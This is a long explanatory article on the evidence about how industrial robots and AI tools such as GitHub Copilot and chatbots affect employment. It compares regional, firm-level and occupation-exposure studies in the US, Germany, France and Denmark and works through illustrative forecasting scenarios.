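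The effect also depends on the period. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the data to 2014, the estimated loss fell to about four jobs per robot. Using data for 2005 to 2016, economists Jon Chung and Yong Suk Lee found that robots first reduced employment and later increased it by 13 to 16 jobs per robot, according to *Each Industrial Robot Installed in Recent Years Created Between 13 and 16* (2023), a commentary from the American technology think tank ITIF. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for 2000 to 2014 is still negative, so the choice of years may not fully explain the difference.

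### From a local estimate to a national one

The estimate of six jobs lost per robot is a difference between regions, so multiplying it by the number of robots in the country would ignore the effects that regions share. Robots in Detroit make cars cheaper for buyers in Omaha and can raise the incomes of shareholders anywhere. To account for these effects, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a mathematical model of regions that trade with one another.

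They took several of the model's values from other research. For example, they assumed that using robots cuts costs by about 30 per cent and that a robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over. They then chose two remaining values so that the model reproduced their local estimates. One is how strongly people's willingness to work responds to wages, and the other is how easily suppliers can provide more robot services.

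In the model, one more robot per thousand workers reduces the national employment share by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. That is 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in total.

The local loss of 0.39 points comes from comparing regions. The model in effect adds back about 0.19 points to the average region for benefits from other regions. Regional data can't directly confirm that adjustment, because regions without robots benefit too. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about the national figures than the local ones, although the results changed little when they tried other reasonable values.

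Those tests don't change the structure of the model. It has industries but no individual firms that can close, and its regions trade only with one another. If robots helped American factories take customers from foreign ones, the model would treat those customers as taken from factories in other American regions. The actual national loss could then be smaller than 3.3 jobs per robot.

### Why Germany lost factory jobs but not total employment

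*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same approach to 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014. Counties with greater exposure to robots lost manufacturing jobs relative to others, but the effect was about half as large as in the United States, even though Germany had many more robots per worker. New service jobs, especially in local firms that serve other businesses, fully offset the loss. An earlier presentation of the research, *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018), estimated the loss at two manufacturing jobs per robot.

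Few of these losses were layoffs. Robots made existing workers more likely to stay at their plants, where many moved into new and often better-paid tasks. The plants instead hired fewer young people, and those they didn't hire started their careers in services. Neither a survey of layoffs nor a study of a plant's existing workers would detect jobs lost through reduced hiring.

Dauth and colleagues found that robots hardly changed the average earnings of the manufacturing workers they followed, because gains for people who kept their jobs at the same plant offset significant losses for those who had to leave.

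The manufacturing losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions. Dauth and colleagues suggest that labour-market institutions may help explain why countries adapt differently. Strong unions might explain why German plants retrained people instead of dismissing them, but they don't obviously explain why service firms created so many jobs.

The German total of zero also comes from comparing regions, so it means that counties exposed to robots did no worse than other counties, not that robots had no effect on German employment. Robots could have increased national employment if German carmakers used them to win customers abroad and the extra income created jobs throughout the country, or reduced it if factories with robots took business from counties without them. According to the 2018 presentation, national effects can't be calculated from local ones without a model.

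### Separating trade from technology

Regional data are better suited to comparing two causes of job losses if the causes affected different places. *Untangling Trade and Technology* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2015) compared the effects of Chinese imports and computers across American commuting zones between 1980 and 2007.

Autor and colleagues measured a zone's exposure to trade by the growth of Chinese imports in its industries. Providence, Rhode Island, an old manufacturing centre, faced an increase of $3,490 per worker between 2000 and 2007, while New Orleans faced only $490. To exclude the effect of changes in American demand, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries as an instrument.

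For technology, they measured the share of workers in routine occupations, such as bookkeeping and repetitive factory work, which computers could most easily take over. They scored each occupation as

routine intensity = log(routine tasks) − log(manual tasks) − log(abstract tasks),

and counted the third of employment with the highest scores in 1980 as routine. A zone's industries in 1950, long before cheap computers, served as an instrument for its share of routine jobs.

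Zones more exposed to Chinese imports lost many manufacturing jobs, and more of their residents were out of work. Zones with more routine jobs lost some of those jobs but gained professional, managerial and manual ones, and their total employment didn't fall. The effect of trade on manufacturing grew as imports accelerated in the 2000s. The effect of computers on manufacturing was largest in the 1980s and smallest in the 2000s, but outside manufacturing it grew over time.

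Autor and colleagues could separate the two effects because the places most exposed to each, and the main periods of each, overlapped little. They therefore didn't have to divide up a single total, whereas the accounting studies do. Their result doesn't contradict the finding that robots reduced employment, because the two studies measure different technologies. Acemoglu and Restrepo found almost no correlation across industries between the spread of robots and the share of routine jobs (−0.01).

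The comparison can't show what would have happened to a particular factory that faced both threats. If imports led a factory in Providence to automate and cut 30 jobs, those losses would count as trade losses in the study, because they would not have happened without the imports. The comparison also doesn't show whether modern machines saved any factories from Chinese competition.

### Simulating Denmark without robots

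The national American figure relies on a model to fill in what regional data can't show. Other economists use a structural model, which covers the whole economy from the start, including how firms decide to buy robots and how workers choose jobs. They adjust the model until it resembles the real economy, run it again without robots, and take the difference between the two runs as the estimated effect of robots.

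Humlum (2021) built a model of this kind for Denmark in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*. In the model, a manufacturer pays a one-off cost to install robots and then produces more cheaply. Robots are a better investment for larger firms, as with the pump factory and its smaller rival, but a small firm may also buy them if its installation cost is unusually low. A firm can also wait for the cost to fall.

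This matches the Danish records, in which robot users were on average 2.61 times as large as other manufacturers in 2018, and about 70 per cent of adopters had bought robots in only one year.

Humlum used an event study to measure how adopting robots affects a firm. He compared 454 adopters with firms in the same industry that, in the three years before adoption, had similar sales and spent a similar share of their wage bill on production-line staff. The adopters' sales rose by about 20 per cent relative to the other firms, and their total wage bill by 8 per cent. Their spending on wages fell by about 20 per cent for production workers, such as welders and assemblers, and rose by 30 per cent for technicians, engineers and researchers.

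When only one of two similar firms bought robots, Humlum attributes the purchase to that firm's lower installation costs. If the firm instead bought robots because it expected a large order, the comparison would exaggerate the robots' effect on sales, as in the other studies of adopters.

The model calculates what happens to everyone else when many firms adopt robots, which the event study doesn't show. It does this through three main links. Firms with robots charge less and take customers from firms without them. Lower prices let everyone buy more with their wages. Production workers can move into other occupations, although switching is hard, especially for older people. For each year, the model finds the wages at which employers want to hire as many people in each occupation as want to work in it.

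Humlum then made robots so expensive in the model that no firm would buy one. Average real wages in 2019 were 0.8 per cent higher in Denmark than in this simulation. Wages for production workers in manufacturing, who made up about 3 per cent of all workers, were 5.4 per cent lower, while those for technical staff in manufacturing were 3.3 per cent higher. An earlier version, Humlum (2019), gave the same average gain but a loss of 6 per cent for production workers and a gain of 2.3 per cent for technical staff.

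### Which Danish results depend on assumptions

The event study comes largely from data, but the wage effects also depend on values and rules that Humlum had to choose.

| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Changes in sales and wage bills at adopters | Comparison with similar firms |
| Cost of installing robots | Chosen to match how quickly robots spread and how large adopters were |
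| How strongly customers respond to prices | An elasticity of 4, taken from other research |
| How strongly workers respond to pay when choosing an occupation | A typical value from other research |
| Number of manufacturers | Taken as given |
| Unemployment | Left out |

The estimated gain in the average wage depends on how strongly customers are assumed to respond to prices. With an elasticity of 4, a 1 per cent price cut raises the value of sales by about 3 per cent, so a 20 per cent rise in sales implies that robots made production about 7 per cent more efficient. With an elasticity of 6, the same rise in sales would imply an efficiency gain of only about 4 per cent. Prices would then fall less, so the average wage gain would probably be smaller.

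The result for production workers depends even more on how readily they change occupation. In the model, their wages would have fallen by about 40 per cent if nobody could switch. Humlum's estimate of workers' response to pay, based on Danish data, implied much less switching than other studies had found, so the model uses a typical value from those studies instead. The Danish estimate would probably have produced a larger wage loss. The evidence that robots reduced demand for production workers at adopting firms is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the estimated wage loss of 5.4 per cent.

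Different assumptions may also help explain why robots raise average wages in the Danish model but lower them in the American one. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, local suppliers can't easily expand their robot services, so the suppliers keep part of the savings as higher income. Humlum assumes that the world market sets the price of robots and that it doesn't rise when Danish firms buy more.

Humlum's model can't measure total job losses, because every worker in it always has a job in some occupation. A welder who loses a factory job in the model must take another one, perhaps at lower pay, whereas many of the Americans in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data stopped working altogether.

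The model also assumes that firms never close, so every manufacturer is an always-surviving firm. A manufacturer that loses customers to rivals with robots shrinks but stays open, and one that needed robots to avoid bankruptcy survives in the simulation without them. Danish manufacturers in the model also compete for customers only with one another, so the simulation without robots leaves out any business they would have lost to foreign producers.

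These omissions matter for policy. Humlum tested a 30 per cent tax on robots in the model and found it a costly way to help production workers, and warned that workers would lose more if the tax put some manufacturers out of business.

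## Evidence on AI from firms and occupations

Humlum had records of which Danish manufacturers had bought robots. General-purpose AI is harder to trace, because an employee can open a chatbot in a browser without telling anyone, and an employer can pay for licences that hardly anybody uses. Economists have studied its effect on jobs either by identifying firms that adopted it or by comparing occupations more exposed to it with those less exposed.

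Estimates of AI adoption depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, cites Allen's comparison of American surveys, which put adoption at about 18 per cent of firms but 41 per cent of workers. In October 2025, 10 per cent of businesses told the US Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods and services. The bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and by late April 2026 the figure was 19.8 per cent, according to Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*. Yu and colleagues applied a stricter test to the large American companies in the S&P 500 share index. They had a language model score each company's annual report to the financial regulator, and concluded that 11 per cent had built AI deeply into their business in 2025, while another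 10 per cent used it in production.

A study that compares AI adopters with non-adopters will understate AI's effect on jobs if many of the "non-adopters" have staff who use AI anyway, which can happen when the definition of adoption is loose.

### Contract reviews and a coding assistant

In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) avoided much of this problem by studying a single product whose sales they could observe. GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types and answers questions about existing code. GitHub began selling it to companies in January 2023. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs Dillon. The study covers 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub and together employed 38 per cent of American programmers. Few of these firms had another coding assistant they could use. In a 2023 survey of developers, 56 per cent regularly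 used Copilot and 4.9 per cent used its main rival for businesses.

As with robots, the firms that adopted Copilot were larger and had been hiring faster. Their hiring of technical staff surged in 2021 and fell back in 2022, before companies could buy Copilot. The table shows the results of two ordinary comparisons for these firms, followed by the result of Raymond and Dillon's own method.

| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
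|---|---|---|
| Before and after each firm adopted Copilot | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| Adopters and firms that never adopted, before and after ChatGPT's release | −10.1% | +6.7% |
| Firms with earlier and later contract reviews | −7.6% | −1.6% (not significant) |

The ordinary comparisons suggest that AI reduced hiring and raised employment at the same firms. The 2021 hiring boom can explain both results. Later hiring looks low compared with the boom, and later headcount looks high because it includes people hired during the boom.

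Raymond and Dillon used the dates of firms' contract reviews with GitHub, which sells Copilot, as an instrument for Copilot adoption. Large companies rarely let staff install software on their own. Lawyers, security specialists and buyers have to approve a new product, and it is easiest to bring them together when a contract with the seller is already up for review. Every firm in the sample had a review scheduled with GitHub, on a date set before Copilot went on sale. A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore had an earlier opportunity to buy Copilot than one with a review in November, for reasons that probably had nothing to do with how many programmers it wanted.

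A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for a review. They also hired 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers a month, with a margin of error from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. Separations, which include resignations and dismissals, didn't rise detectably, although the data can't rule out an increase of up to 12 per cent. AI seems to have reduced hiring at these firms rather than caused the kind of layoffs that employers announce.

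Technical headcount didn't change detectably either, but the estimate of −1.6 per cent is about what slower hiring would produce. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, so a 7.6 per cent fall in hiring means 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2 per cent of the technical workforce. A loss of that size is too small to distinguish from chance in this study after one year.

### From 7.6 per cent to 29 per cent

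The 7.6 per cent figure is an average over all firms that reached a review. The review made no difference to most of them, because some would have bought Copilot by then anyway and others still hadn't bought it. Suppose 100 equally large firms reach their reviews, 20 adopt Copilot as a result, and hiring across all 100 falls by 8 per cent. If the review changed nothing at the other 80, the whole fall happened at those 20, so their hiring must have dropped by 8 / 0.20, or 40 per cent.

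Raymond and Dillon did the same division with logarithms:

effect of adoption = effect of review on log hiring / effect of review on adoption

= −0.079 / 0.193 = −0.41.

A change of −0.41 in the logarithm is a fall of about 34 per cent. The same calculation with quarterly data gives 29 per cent, the figure they emphasise, which would reduce the average firm's technical hires from about 55 a quarter to 39. Dividing by a small number magnifies error, so the margin around the 29 per cent estimate runs from a fall of 61 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent. The evidence that reviews reduced hiring is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much Copilot reduced hiring at firms that adopted it because of a review.

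The division also assumes that a review affects hiring only by leading firms to buy Copilot. That assumption would be wrong if firms tended to set their hiring budgets at the same time of year as their reviews. Raymond and Dillon tested this with reviews from before Copilot went on sale and found no effect on hiring. But they could follow those firms for only two quarters, and the fall in hiring after later reviews appeared mainly in the third and fourth. A second test is more convincing. Hiring of accountants, which a general budget cut should also have reduced, did not fall in the year after a review.

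The pattern across jobs also suggests that Copilot caused the fall in hiring. Raymond and Dillon used a language model to estimate, from job descriptions written before the launch, how much of each technical role consisted of writing and checking code. Hiring fell mainly for junior workers in the roles with the most coding. Among firms that adopted because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 per cent, while hiring of experienced ones did not change significantly. The gap between junior and experienced hiring widened significantly more in roles with a lot of coding than in other technical roles, which a general hiring freeze wouldn't explain. Before Copilot, 72 per cent of junior technical recruits started in coding-heavy roles. The estimates imply that adoption reduced this share to 52 per cent.

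Quarterly technical hiring at the firms in the sample fell by 16 people per firm, or 29 per cent, between 2022 and 2024. Raymond and Dillon calculated that Copilot could explain 10 per cent of this fall if the average effect of a review applied to every firm, 19 per cent if only the firms that adopted because of a review reduced their hiring, and 51 per cent if Copilot affected all adopters equally. Even in the last case, about half of the fall had other causes, which might include higher interest rates or a correction after firms hired too many people during the pandemic.

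### Rivals and survival in the Copilot study

Raymond and Dillon warn that the effect on the whole labour market could be larger or smaller than the effect on these firms. If adopters used Copilot to take customers from competitors, the competitors may have cut jobs too, but graduates whom large adopters no longer hire may find work at smaller companies or in other technical roles. The study does not measure job cuts at competitors or track whether these graduates find other work.

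The study also can't show whether Copilot kept any firm open, because it follows the same 5,414 firms every month from January 2021 to June 2025, and so includes only firms that survived. The average firm was 47 years old and employed more than 8,000 people. At that size, 16 fewer technical hires a quarter are less than 0.2 per cent of the workforce, and few such firms are likely to have depended on a coding assistant to survive. The estimates are therefore probably close to the effect on firms that would have survived with or without Copilot. The sample would not include a start-up that would have run out of money without AI, or a software contractor that lost its clients to AI.

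In the period studied, Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions. Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent that can carry out tasks with several steps, had no version for businesses until August 2025, two months after the employment data end. Raymond and Dillon think agents could replace more junior work or begin to replace senior work, but that firms might start hiring juniors again if AI disappoints or experienced engineers become scarce.

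### AI at French firms

*How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) is the AI counterpart to Aghion's research on French industrial equipment. It uses official surveys to identify 232 firms that began using AI between 2017 and 2020 and 636 that did not. Adopters' employment and sales both rose by about 5 per cent relative to other firms in the same broad industry.

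Employment at these firms grew even in occupations that researchers had classed as easy for AI to replace. It rose in these occupations where firms used AI in production or computer security, but fell slightly where they used it for administration. In their online appendix, Aghion and colleagues report that different types of occupation kept the same shares of employment after firms adopted AI. The growth was therefore spread across the whole firm, as we would expect if AI had made firms more competitive, or if firms that were about to expand had adopted AI.

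The study has no instrument to separate those explanations. The adopters averaged 108 employees and the other firms 35. Aghion and colleagues point out that in their research on industrial equipment, a similar comparison gave much the same result as their instrument. That is somewhat reassuring, but firms may buy AI for different reasons than they buy industrial equipment. The study also doesn't cover generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, which few firms used before 2022.

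The sample includes only firms with data for every year from 2014 to 2022, so it leaves out firms that closed during that period. Including them could change the result, as in the Spanish study of robots. If all firms were the same size, five extra closures per 100 adopters would be enough to cancel the 5 per cent gain.

American studies that compare firms adopting AI with other firms have produced conflicting results. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, summarises research by Hosseini and Lichtinger on the online résumés of 65 million workers. At firms that advertised for people to introduce generative AI, junior employment fell by about 9 per cent relative to other firms within six quarters, mostly because hiring slowed. But a study of Copilot by Baird and co-authors found that adoption was associated with more entry-level hiring. This conflict is unsurprising, because in Raymond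 and Dillon's table the apparent effect on the same firms changed sign with the method.

### Chatbots at Danish workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They chose eleven occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including software developers, office clerks and teachers. About 43 per cent of workplaces encouraged staff to use chatbots. After ChatGPT's release, total hours at these workplaces changed no differently from hours at other workplaces, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than 2 per cent. They found no difference in hiring or separations either.

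Workers at the other workplaces also used AI. Where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had used one at work and 7 per cent used one daily. Where employers offered encouragement, a company chatbot and training, 93 per cent had used one and 28 per cent used one daily. The study therefore compares heavier use with lighter use, which makes any effect harder to find.

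As with the German estimates for robots, a difference of zero could hide job losses at both kinds of workplace, if those with AI cut jobs but took work from those without it. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such spillovers and found that the eleven occupations kept a stable share of about 20 per cent of all hours and earnings in Denmark. They also found that 99.5 per cent of workers who didn't use chatbots said AI had not affected their pay. The stable share is the stronger evidence because it covers the whole economy, including workplaces that closed. These occupations are therefore unlikely to have had large job losses by the end of 2024.

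The workplace estimates cover fewer closures. Humlum and Vestergaard drew their main sample from people working in June 2024, so it excludes workplaces that had shut by then.

The Danish and American results may not conflict. Raymond and Dillon found a large fall in one kind of hiring, but it was a tiny part of total employment, so a study of all hours at a workplace could easily miss it. The Danish estimates for software developers alone are close to zero, but too imprecise to show whether the results conflict.

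### Young workers in exposed occupations

Most of the public debate about AI and jobs draws on studies that rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, or already does for some users. They compare employment in more and less exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but don't observe which firms have adopted AI.

The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records for millions of American workers. The August 2026 revision, with data to June, found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the gap for young workers has widened steadily since the first version appeared in August 2025.

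The 19 per cent figure is relative, like the regional estimates for robots, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of jobs in the exposed occupations disappeared. The gap would also be 19 per cent if employment fell from 100 to 95 in those occupations and rose from 100 to 117 in the others.

In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau found a similar pattern in separate data. Tucker grouped employers by industry and state. In the fifth of groups most exposed to AI, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Tucker estimated that higher interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Even a quarter would leave about 9 of the 12 percentage points unexplained. Tucker found no evidence that higher rates explained the rapid fall in hiring at the most exposed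 firms.

Ruling out interest rates doesn't prove that AI was the cause. Other evidence on the young-worker gap points in both directions:

- The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the gap remains after controls for interest rates and remote work, and without technology companies.
- Gan cites a study by Lambert and Schindler in which the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply, and often vanished, once they allowed for how easily people could do each job from home.
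- Gan's own research found that employment had grown more slowly since 2012 in white-collar occupations that mainly produce first drafts, code or calculations, with no break after 2022.
- Similar relative declines followed the American recessions of 2001 and 2008, according to earlier work by Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen.

Humlum and Vestergaard could test the link more directly because they observed both occupations and adoption. Early-career employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations too, and the overall share of young workers dropped by about 0.6 percentage points. But the share fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The largest difference consistent with their data is about 0.33 points. Since 43 per cent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, this could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, of the decline.

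Employers who stopped recruiting because they expected AI to do the work later might be in either group, so the Danish test doesn't rule out every way AI could have reduced hiring. The data also don't cover 2025 and 2026, when the American gap was still widening. For junior programmers, Raymond and Dillon's study is better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of occupations. For other young workers in exposed jobs, the decline is well documented but its cause is still disputed.

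### Why occupations can't show whether AI saved a firm

Suppose a company employs ten young programmers, who are highly exposed to AI, and ten young repair technicians, who are not. The table shows three ways AI could affect the company and what an economist would learn in each case by comparing the two occupations.

| With AI | Without AI | Programmers compared with technicians | True effect on jobs |
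|---|---|---|---|
| 7 programmers, 10 technicians | 10 of each | 30% lower | −3 |
| 7 programmers, 10 technicians | The company closes | 30% lower | +17 |
| The company closes after losing customers to a rival with AI | 10 of each | No difference | −20 |

Comparing the two occupations gives the same result whether AI eliminated three jobs or saved 17. If competition from a rival using AI forces the company to close, both occupations lose ten jobs and the comparison shows no effect, because it removes effects common to both.

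Some controls that make these studies more reliable in other ways make this problem worse. In the November 2025 version of the payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 16 per cent relative decline for young workers after controlling for shocks to each firm. This control prevents a bad year at one company from looking like an effect of AI on its programmers. But if AI rescued or ruined the company, the control removes that effect too, because it was also a shock to the whole firm.

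Without the control, the gap between exposed and other occupations would reflect some of the jobs saved by firms' survival. If AI mainly kept software companies in business, more programmers would be employed than without it, and the gap would be smaller. But nobody could tell from the gap how many jobs had been cut and how many kept. Tucker's groups of employers include firms that opened or closed, as regional totals do, but they too show only the net change.

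### How much job loss a null result leaves open

Many exposure studies find no clear difference between more and less exposed occupations. They include research by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, whose results people often cite as evidence that AI has not yet eliminated many jobs. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked how large a loss such studies could have missed. They assumed that

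change in log employment = −q × share of work time spent using AI,

where q measures how strongly employment falls as people do more of their work with AI.

To judge whether a value of q is large, Meng and Chen compare it with the value q would have if employers had turned all the time saved by generative AI into job cuts. From late 2024 to mid-2026, American workers spent 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours. Over the dates that match the Budget Lab's comparison, each hour of use saved about 0.36 hours, so the benchmark for q is 0.36.

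Meng and Chen then repeated the Budget Lab's comparison using the US government's monthly household survey. The data were consistent with values of q up to 0.39. If all the saved time became lost jobs, q would be 0.36, so the comparison can't rule that out. Suppose programmers use AI for 20 per cent of their working time and nurses for 5 per cent. Turning all the saved time into job cuts would reduce programmers' employment relative to nurses' by about 5.4 per cent (15 × 0.36), and the data are consistent with a fall of up to about 5.9 per cent.

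Meng and Chen got a similar result when they repeated a study by Bharat Chandar, where the limit was 0.45 and the benchmark 0.35. When they removed earlier trends from the Budget Lab comparison, the limit was between 0.37 and 0.39, depending on when the trend began. These margins are small, so slightly better data might rule out the benchmark. The calculation assumes that time spent using AI is proportional to an occupation's measured exposure, and that employment responds the same way everywhere. Meng and Chen acknowledge making some of their choices after seeing the results.

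None of this is evidence that the losses happened, because the data are also consistent with no loss. On these assumptions, employers would have eliminated only about 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of jobs if they had turned all the saved time into job cuts, because AI had saved so little time. The absence of a clear effect during those years is therefore weak evidence that employers keep people on when AI saves time.

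### Lost customers and new firms

The studies of Copilot, French firms and Danish workplaces all leave out at least some businesses that closed, and none estimates whether adopters survive more often. AI could plausibly raise or lower a firm's chances of survival. Yu and colleagues found that profit margins in the S&P 500 follow a J-curve, dipping at intermediate stages of adoption before rising at firms that have integrated AI more fully. They stress that this pattern is descriptive, not causal. If adoption does cause the dip, a giant company can wait for profits to recover, but a small one with heavy debts may close first. AI would then save some firms and close others, and economists couldn't use Lee's narrower bounds.

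A firm can also close because its customers adopt AI. Suppose a translation agency with 30 staff works for a bank, a hospital and a carmaker. All three start using AI to translate their documents, and each hires one person to check the results, so the agency closes. Separate studies of banks, hospitals and carmakers would each show that the firm using AI gained a job, but none would count the 30 jobs lost at the agency.

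When a firm that uses robots takes business from a rival, the job gains and losses usually occur in the same industry, so an industry total includes both. But the agency and its clients belong to four different industries. To connect the lost jobs to AI, an economist would need to know who the agency's customers were and what they used instead. If the agency had bought AI software in its final year, a study of adopters could even record it as a firm that closed because of its own automation.

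The closest evidence comes from websites where businesses hire freelancers. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of these markets and found that demand for work that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, had fallen by 20 to 50 per cent, while demand for AI-related tasks had risen. A freelance translator is in effect a one-person firm, so this resembles what happens to an agency when its clients switch to AI. But the fall in demand doesn't show how many freelancers quit, and agencies with long-term contracts may lose customers more slowly.

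AI may also help new firms open, and a sample of established companies leaves out the jobs at those new firms. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, examined every company registration in China up to the end of 2024. After ChatGPT's release, registrations surged in areas where more people already had AI skills. Cai and colleagues attribute about 6 per cent of new firms nationwide to generative AI. All the increase came from small firms, while fewer large ones opened.

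Economists can't simply add those registrations to the jobs AI created, because some of the new companies may employ only their founder, others may soon close, and some will have taken customers from existing businesses. If a designer leaves an agency, sets up alone with the help of AI and takes two of its clients, the records show a new firm, but total employment may have fallen.

Raymond and Dillon suggest that other researchers could reuse their method, because many software companies sell AI through contracts with fixed review dates. If a seller had thousands of small customers, researchers might be able to compare closures among firms with early and late reviews. This would be difficult because a firm that falls behind its competitors may take several years to close, and within about a year nearly all the customers would have had their reviews and the same chance to buy.

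## Forecasting the effect of general-purpose AI on jobs

Even a perfect study of the first firms to adopt AI would describe a period when their rivals didn't have it. Forecasters usually want to know about a later period, when nearly every firm has it. The French research on robots shows that evidence from the first period can be a poor guide to the second.

### Why robot estimates don't scale up

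In that research, a rise of 20 percentage points in robot adoption was associated with a fall of 3.2 per cent in industry employment, or 0.16 per cent for each point. Someone who thinks of AI as another kind of robot might multiply that by 100 and predict that AI will eliminate 16 per cent of jobs, or about one in six, if every firm adopts it.

But the losses in France occurred because some firms had robots and others didn't. An MIT News article explains that early adopters expand at the expense of competitors "whose costs are not going down". Once every French firm has robots, none has this advantage over the others.

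Suppose ten pump makers employ 100 people each, and the total number of pumps they sell is fixed. Robots cut the labour needed for each pump by a fifth, and a firm with robots sells twice as many pumps as a firm without them.

| Firms with robots | Jobs at each firm with robots | Jobs at each firm without | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 133 | 83 | 933 |
| 5 | 107 | 67 | 867 |
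| 10 | 80 | – | 800 |

When two of the ten firms have robots, the industry has lost 6.7 per cent of its jobs. Scaling that up to all ten firms predicts a loss of 33 per cent, but the true loss is 20 per cent. The prediction is too high because the first two adopters win enough customers to make a third of all pumps, which later adopters can't do. The adopters' own growth is even more misleading. Employment at the first two firms rises by 33 per cent, but once all ten have robots, each firm employs 20 per cent fewer people than it did at the start.

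The real loss at full adoption could be smaller still if cheaper pumps attracted foreign customers. Acemoglu and colleagues also note that their total excludes any jobs that higher productivity in one industry creates in others. But robots might displace more people at the firms that adopt last than at those that adopt first. The 16 per cent figure is therefore not a forecast for robots, let alone for AI.

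### Two scenarios for the same technology

A forecaster can state each assumption separately instead of scaling up an old estimate. The two invented scenarios below each concern an industry with 1,000 workers, 600 at firms that adopt AI and 400 at firms that don't. Scenario A is a service that customers can buy from abroad, such as online customer support. Scenario B is a local service, such as letting agencies' work of finding tenants and managing flats. The table lists what a forecaster has to specify.

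| What to specify | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Tasks replaced | AI does 30 per cent of the work at adopting firms |
| Cost savings | Adopters' costs and prices fall by 20 per cent, after paying for the AI |
| Response of demand | Adopters sell 50 per cent more; a third of the extra sales are new business and the rest come from rivals |
| Rivals that lose sales | **Scenario A:** foreign firms. **Scenario B:** domestic firms |
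| Closures | Without AI, one adopter with 100 workers would close and the same rivals would take its customers; with AI, every adopter stays open |
| New firms and tasks | 20 jobs |
| Speed | Everything happens within five years, before any rival adopts AI |

Adopters need 30 per cent fewer workers for each sale but sell 50 per cent more, so they employ 600 × 0.7 × 1.5, or 630 people. Without AI, their extra sales would have taken 300 workers. Rivals used to make two-thirds of those sales, so they lose 200 jobs.

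| Jobs | Scenario A: traded service | Scenario B: local service |
|---|---|---|
| With AI: adopters | 630 | 630 |
| With AI: domestic rivals | 400 | 200 |
| With AI: new firms and tasks | 20 | 20 |
| **Total with AI** | **1,050** | **850** |
| Without AI: adopters that stay open | 500 | 500 |
| Without AI: domestic rivals | 400 | 500 |
| **Total without AI** | **900** | **1,000** |
| Effect on domestic jobs | +150 | −150 |
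| Effect on jobs abroad | −300 | 0 |

AI adds 150 domestic jobs in scenario A and eliminates 150 in scenario B, although the technology, the savings and the adopters' growth are the same. A study of the adopters alone would find 630 jobs in both scenarios. Across all countries, AI eliminates 150 jobs in both.

The gain in scenario A may not last, because foreign firms can adopt AI too. If every firm did so, none would take customers from another. Each firm's sales would rise by only a sixth, all of it from new business, and it would need 0.7 × 1.17, or about 82 per cent, of its original workforce. A forecast of job gains in the first two years and a forecast of job losses in the tenth could therefore both be correct.

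### How AI differs from robots

Robots spread mainly through a few manufacturing industries, whereas AI is entering many industries at once. In August 2026 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics published a ranking of occupations by their exposure to AI. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives, are in the highest group. The ranking only compares occupations with one another, so it doesn't show how many of those jobs will disappear.

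Because general-purpose AI can be used in so many industries, workers will have a harder time adjusting and economists will have a harder time measuring its effect. A welder who lost a job to a robot could look for work in an industry without robots, but AI may reduce hiring in every industry that employs office clerks. Economists also have fewer unaffected industries for comparison, and comparing regions will leave out more of the total effect.

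Firms can also rent AI by the month, whereas a factory has to buy and install a robot before it saves any labour. The small pump maker that would have needed almost eight years to recover the cost of a robot could afford a subscription. AI may therefore reach small firms sooner than robots did, and borrowing to buy it should cause fewer firms to fail. But a supplier can raise the rent after a firm has dismissed the people who used to do the work.

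AI can also turn a local service into a traded one. A letting agency needs local staff to answer calls from tenants, partly because they know the language and the rules. If AI can translate the calls and look up the rules, an agency abroad could take over the office work and leave only the viewings to local staff. The industry would then move from scenario B towards scenario A, except that the domestic firms could be the ones losing customers. Conversely, a company that sends its customer support abroad might bring it home and give most of it to AI, much as some manufacturers have done with robots.

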